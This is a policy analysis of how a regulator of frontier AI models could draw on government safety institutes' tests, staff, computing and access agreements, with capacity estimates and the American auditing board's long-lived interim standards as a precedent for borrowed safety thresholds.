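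A regulator that inherited tests from a safety institute would not have to start with a developer's tests. The government chose chemistry as the subject of one such test, and Scale's head of policy said that the government must make policy decisions. But Scale knows the questions, and Meta, a frontier developer, bought nearly half of Scale in 2025. Before using a test like this to block a release, a regulator should own the questions and replace enough of them that no company connected with a developer knows the full set.

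It would also have to state how precise the score is. If the 600 questions are like a random sample of all the relevant ones, a score near 65% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 8,700 questions. If the legal limit is 65% and the regulator must prove that a model is over it, the regulator can act only on scores above about 69%. If the developer must prove that its model is under the limit, the model has to score below about 61%. A model that scores 66% would be released under the first rule and held back under the second, so the law must specify who bears the burden of proof.

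A regulator could make its tests more repeatable by copying some of the practices of the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute writes and approves its experiments, along with a draft of the report, before it starts work on the model. It also uses one set of tasks to draw out a model's abilities and a separate set to measure the final score. But testers choose the final prompts and settings only once they have the model, so a company could object that the testers tried harder with its model than with a rival's. A regulator would need to log these choices and make a comparable effort with each developer's model. Software grades many of the answers, so human experts should regrade a sample when a result is close to the threshold.

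Appeals are hard to reconcile with keeping test questions secret. The UK institute wants developers to guarantee that they won't log its tests, because a question the developer has recorded is no longer secret. But a developer appealing a failed test will want to see the questions. One compromise would be to let an independent expert examine the full record for the court, and to retire any question the developer sees.

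### Staff, computers and access to models

An institute can lend experienced testers to a regulator within weeks. Khan notes that the expertise barely exists outside frontier developers, so many of these testers will have worked for one. Rules that allow faster hiring would help the regulator recruit its own staff but would not close the pay gap with industry.

CAISI, however, has a staff of only about 30, so lending five people would take a sixth of them. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, also describes a plan in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. If seconded testers are to produce legal evidence, they should take instructions only from the regulator, so that a developer can't claim that somebody else directed the test.

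The regulator will also need secure computers, some cleared for classified work. Sharing an institute's machines would avoid a long procurement, but the regulator would need a record of who handled the model and a digital fingerprint of the exact version tested. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, points out that even small changes can undo a model's safeguards. Its *Safety first?* (2024) warns of a "bait-and-switch", in which the company sells a different version from the one tested. The fingerprint would expose a switch, but the law would need to define how large a change requires a new test.

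Institutes also have agreements that give them access to models before release. The UK institute says good testing requires a version of the model trained without refusals, and the ability to turn safeguards off and train the model further. It also requires regular technical discussions with the company's staff and the results of the company's own tests. These agreements would not automatically entitle a regulator to the same access or to the institute's findings. They can also change with the government's priorities. Axios reports that Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated their agreements with CAISI to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the president's AI plan. A regulator's access would be more secure if its own statute granted it.

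### Intelligence agencies and foreign institutes

Intelligence agencies know more than a new regulator would about who might want to misuse a model. CAISI already works with them, according to ExecutiveGov, but Khan says the necessary security clearances and data-sharing arrangements do not yet exist in usable form. Government agencies have not even had equal access to models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, found that the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release.

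Classified intelligence is poor evidence against developers because they cannot respond to what they are not allowed to see. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by using intelligence to choose what to test for and basing its decision on test results that the developer can contest.

Foreign institutes can help a regulator check whether test results are repeatable. According to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), the US, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India have followed Britain in creating institutes, though only the British one is well resourced. The UK institute also publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. If two institutes ran the same test separately and got similar scores, a court would have more reason to trust the result. The foreign institute would have to be willing to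 explain its work at a hearing, and the developer's government would have to give it access to the model.

### How much testing a small institute can do

OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed the legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

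A rough estimate shows how much this matters. It counts work in evaluator-weeks, each of which is one person testing for one week. The number of developers is Khan's, and the lengths of the three stages of testing follow the UK institute's early account. The other inputs are illustrative guesses:

- Five developers each release four major models a year, which makes 20 releases.
- The first stage takes 12 evaluator-weeks per model (two people for a week and a half in each of four areas of danger).
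- The second stage takes another 12 (four people for a week and a half in each of two areas).
- The third takes 36 (six people for six weeks in one area).
- Two-thirds of an institute's staff are evaluators, who work 44 weeks a year and spend half their time on new releases.

If every model goes through the first stage, half go on to the second and a quarter to the third, the evaluations take 20 × 12 + 10 × 12 + 5 × 36 = 540 evaluator-weeks a year. An institute with 30 staff, like CAISI, has 20 × 44 × ½ = 440 evaluator-weeks available. One with 90 staff, probably a little fewer than the UK institute has, would have 1,320.

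| Workload | Evaluator-weeks needed | Share of capacity with 30 staff | Share of capacity with 90 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 releases, tested in stages as needed | 540 | 123% | 41% |
| 40 releases, tested in stages as needed | 1,080 | 245% | 82% |
| 20 releases, all three stages for each | 1,200 | 273% | 91% |
| 40 releases, all three stages for each | 2,400 | 545% | 182% |

On these assumptions, an institute of CAISI's size would be slightly too small to do the lightest version of the job, while one with 90 staff could put all 20 releases through every stage. The number of releases could easily double if the law also covered major updates or models that companies use only internally.

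The annual totals also don't show whether an institute could handle its busiest weeks. If all 20 evaluators at the smaller institute dropped their other work for four weeks, they would have 80 evaluator-weeks. A full evaluation takes 60, so they could complete one but not two. Under OpenAI's rule, a developer could therefore face less scrutiny by releasing its model at the same time as a rival.

Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. This would protect the public better, but the developer would have to wait because the regulator lacked staff. The extension would need a firm limit, or a government could hold up releases by underfunding the tester.

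More money would help, and estimates of how much are fairly similar. CAISI now has about $15 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged CAISI would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. Khan says the House draft of the Great American AI Act implied about $100 million a year, and the Ada Lovelace Institute says established safety regulators in Britain typically cost more than £100 million. Khan expects scarce experts and classified computing to be bigger constraints than ordinary computing power, because testing a model is much cheaper than training one.

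Private assessors could do some of the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund them, because safety claims still depend on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors the companies choose. This leaves out the government institutes' tests, though no American law requires developers to submit to them. Khan doubts that private assessors are necessary when there are only about five developers, and the table supports her view if the government is willing to pay for an institute of 90 people.

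### Whether the tester should become the regulator

The dispute over merging the two roles began in Britain in 2024. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, universities and civil society, recommends making the UK's safety institute an independent statutory body but not a regulator. It argues that regulatory powers would undermine developers' trust in the safety institute's technical work. Under the proposal, the safety institute would develop tests and standards and share relevant information with regulators. Competent authorities would set technical details such as thresholds, which would not be fixed in statute, and a new regulator for frontier AI might eventually follow.

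The UK institute's early access to GPT-5 and Mythos is consistent with the argument for keeping testers separate from the regulator, but companies may cooperate partly because a bad result has few consequences for them. The proposal to share information with the regulator also weakens that argument, because a developer that fears punishment will care much more about whether the regulator sees the findings than about who employs the testers.

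A legal right of access would reduce the need for trust but not remove it, because a company forced to hand over a model can still answer questions slowly and through its lawyers. The institute could preserve some candour by agreeing in advance on a short list of findings it must report, such as a model crossing a threshold, and keeping other discussions confidential.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to give the UK AI Safety Institute and sector regulators the power to block dangerous models, and called evaluations "meaningless" without it. In May 2024 it noted reports that three of the four main developers had failed to give the Safety Institute the early access it had asked for. It compared voluntary testing to a drug trial in which the manufacturer sets the standards and the regulator can't refuse approval.

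OpenAI fixed the flaws that the UK institute found in GPT-5, so an institute's testing can have an effect even without a power to block releases. But that case doesn't show what a company would do if the institute advised it not to release a model at all, which is when such a power would matter most.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also argues that a model's safety depends on how people use it, so the safety institute should work with sector regulators. This argument makes sense for a medical chatbot, whose risks depend on the patients and doctors who use it. It is less persuasive for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, because any product that gives the public access to that ability is dangerous.

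ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, would completely merge the roles of safety institute and regulator. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn the American institute into an independent agency funded by fees and led by commissioners from both parties. An expert board would set the thresholds and could order a model shut down. ControlAI's international version would give every country's institute similar powers, including the power to delete a developer's systems if the developer broke certain prohibitions. Merging the roles would avoid a slow handover and let the people who understood the tests help set the limits.

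The workload would be enormous, though. ControlAI wants licences for training runs above 10²⁵ operations, for applications built on licensed models, and for data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. A data centre at that last threshold would have to run for more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Licensing such small sites could stop a developer from splitting a large training run among them, but an institute of 30 people that can barely test five companies' models would have to license far more companies. Staggered terms for the commissioners would also protect the agency less now that the president can dismiss them.

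CAISI's mission is a further difficulty. When the Commerce Department renamed the institute in 2025, the Commerce Secretary said that it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). If CAISI became the regulator and kept this mission, it would have to promote the industry while also restraining it.

A merged body would also have to judge its own work. If it had blocked a model because of a flawed test, admitting the flaw would be embarrassing, while a separate institute could point it out more freely. A separate regulator could also investigate the tester's accidents, such as the UK institute's in July 2026. These are stronger reasons for keeping the roles apart than the fear of losing companies' goodwill, because they would still apply if access were compulsory.

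### How long "interim" rules lasted in auditing

A regulator without safety thresholds of its own will probably borrow some from the developers' frameworks. Borrowed rules can last a long time, as they did in American auditing. The accountants' professional association used to write the standards for auditing public companies. In 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress gave this job to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but let it use the association's standards until it wrote its own.

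In April 2003, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) adopted interim standards for auditing, quality control, ethics and independence in *Establishment of Interim Professional Auditing Standards* (2003). PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of Interim Auditing Standards* said that they were, in a sense, "written in disappearing ink", and the board marked the rules with a "T" for temporary. The board had been starting up for only three and a half months and had not had time to review the standards, but it promised to review them one by one.

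According to the SEC's *Opening Statement on Auditing Standards and Rules*, 42 of the 49 interim standards were still in use when the agency's then chair took office in 2021. The board had retired seven in 18 years, and at that rate, retiring the rest would have taken another century.

The PCAOB replaced a group of its most basic standards, which had been largely unchanged for over 20 years (PCAOB 2024). The board adopted a new quality-control standard on the same day, but later postponed it for a year because some firms were struggling to prepare (PCAOB 2025). In September 2026 it relaxed several of the new standard's requirements, including how long firms must keep their records, subject to SEC approval (PCAOB 2026). Unless the date moves again, the interim quality-control standards will lapse on 15 December 2026, more than 23 years after the board adopted them.

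The board had other urgent work at first. PCAOB's *The First 500 Days* describes 17 months devoted mainly to registering accounting firms, starting inspections and setting standards. The interim rules it had borrowed were also hard to disentangle. PCAOB explained at the time that they filled nearly 1,000 pages and that a single new standard affected 48 paragraphs in 26 sections. The rules also had no expiry date, so they stayed in force unless the board acted.

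The standards PCAOB replaced in 2024 had been in use for a long time, but PCAOB says their general principles remain sound. While they were in force, however, the accountants' association updated many of its own standards for auditing private companies, so the regulator was sometimes enforcing an older version than the profession used elsewhere.

Anthropic has revised its framework eight times since 2023, which suggests that borrowed AI thresholds would go out of date much sooner than borrowed auditing standards. AI companies' frameworks are also much shorter than the auditing standards, so a regulator could replace them more easily. It might still feel little pressure to do so, because developers have no reason to complain about a limit that has become too lenient.

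### Safeguards for interim thresholds

The simplest protection is to give every interim threshold an expiry date. Twelve months seems reasonable, since a developer could release four major models in that time. The law must also specify what happens if the regulator has no replacement ready. Developers will gain from delaying the new limit if the old one just lapses, but they will have a reason to help finish the work if a stricter limit recommended by the institute takes effect instead. The regulator could have one short extension if it publicly explained the delay.

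Threshold reviews would use scarce staff time. If a regulator had four interim thresholds and each review took 25 evaluator-weeks, the reviews would take 100 evaluator-weeks in total, nearly a quarter of the capacity of an institute with 30 staff. The regulator should therefore begin with few thresholds and stagger their expiry dates.

The regulator should also publish its reasons for each threshold, along with the harm the threshold is meant to prevent, the number of attempts a model gets, the margin of error, and any wording taken from a developer's framework. Outsiders could then see how much the companies had contributed and whether the regulator had reviewed their contributions as promised. Khan points out that American agencies must normally invite public comments and explain changes to binding rules, a process missing from OpenAI's blueprint. The regulator could still keep the test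 questions and dangerous technical details secret.

Publication should be a legal duty, so that officials cannot suspend it as they did at CAISI in June.

Secondments need limits. Someone on a year's leave from a developer has an interest in that company's results and in its rivals' results, so staying out of the company's own case is not enough. They could help write test questions, with others checking the work, but should not draft a threshold or help decide whether a model passes. People seconded from an institute have less of a conflict, but both groups should observe a waiting period before taking a job with a developer whose models they have tested.
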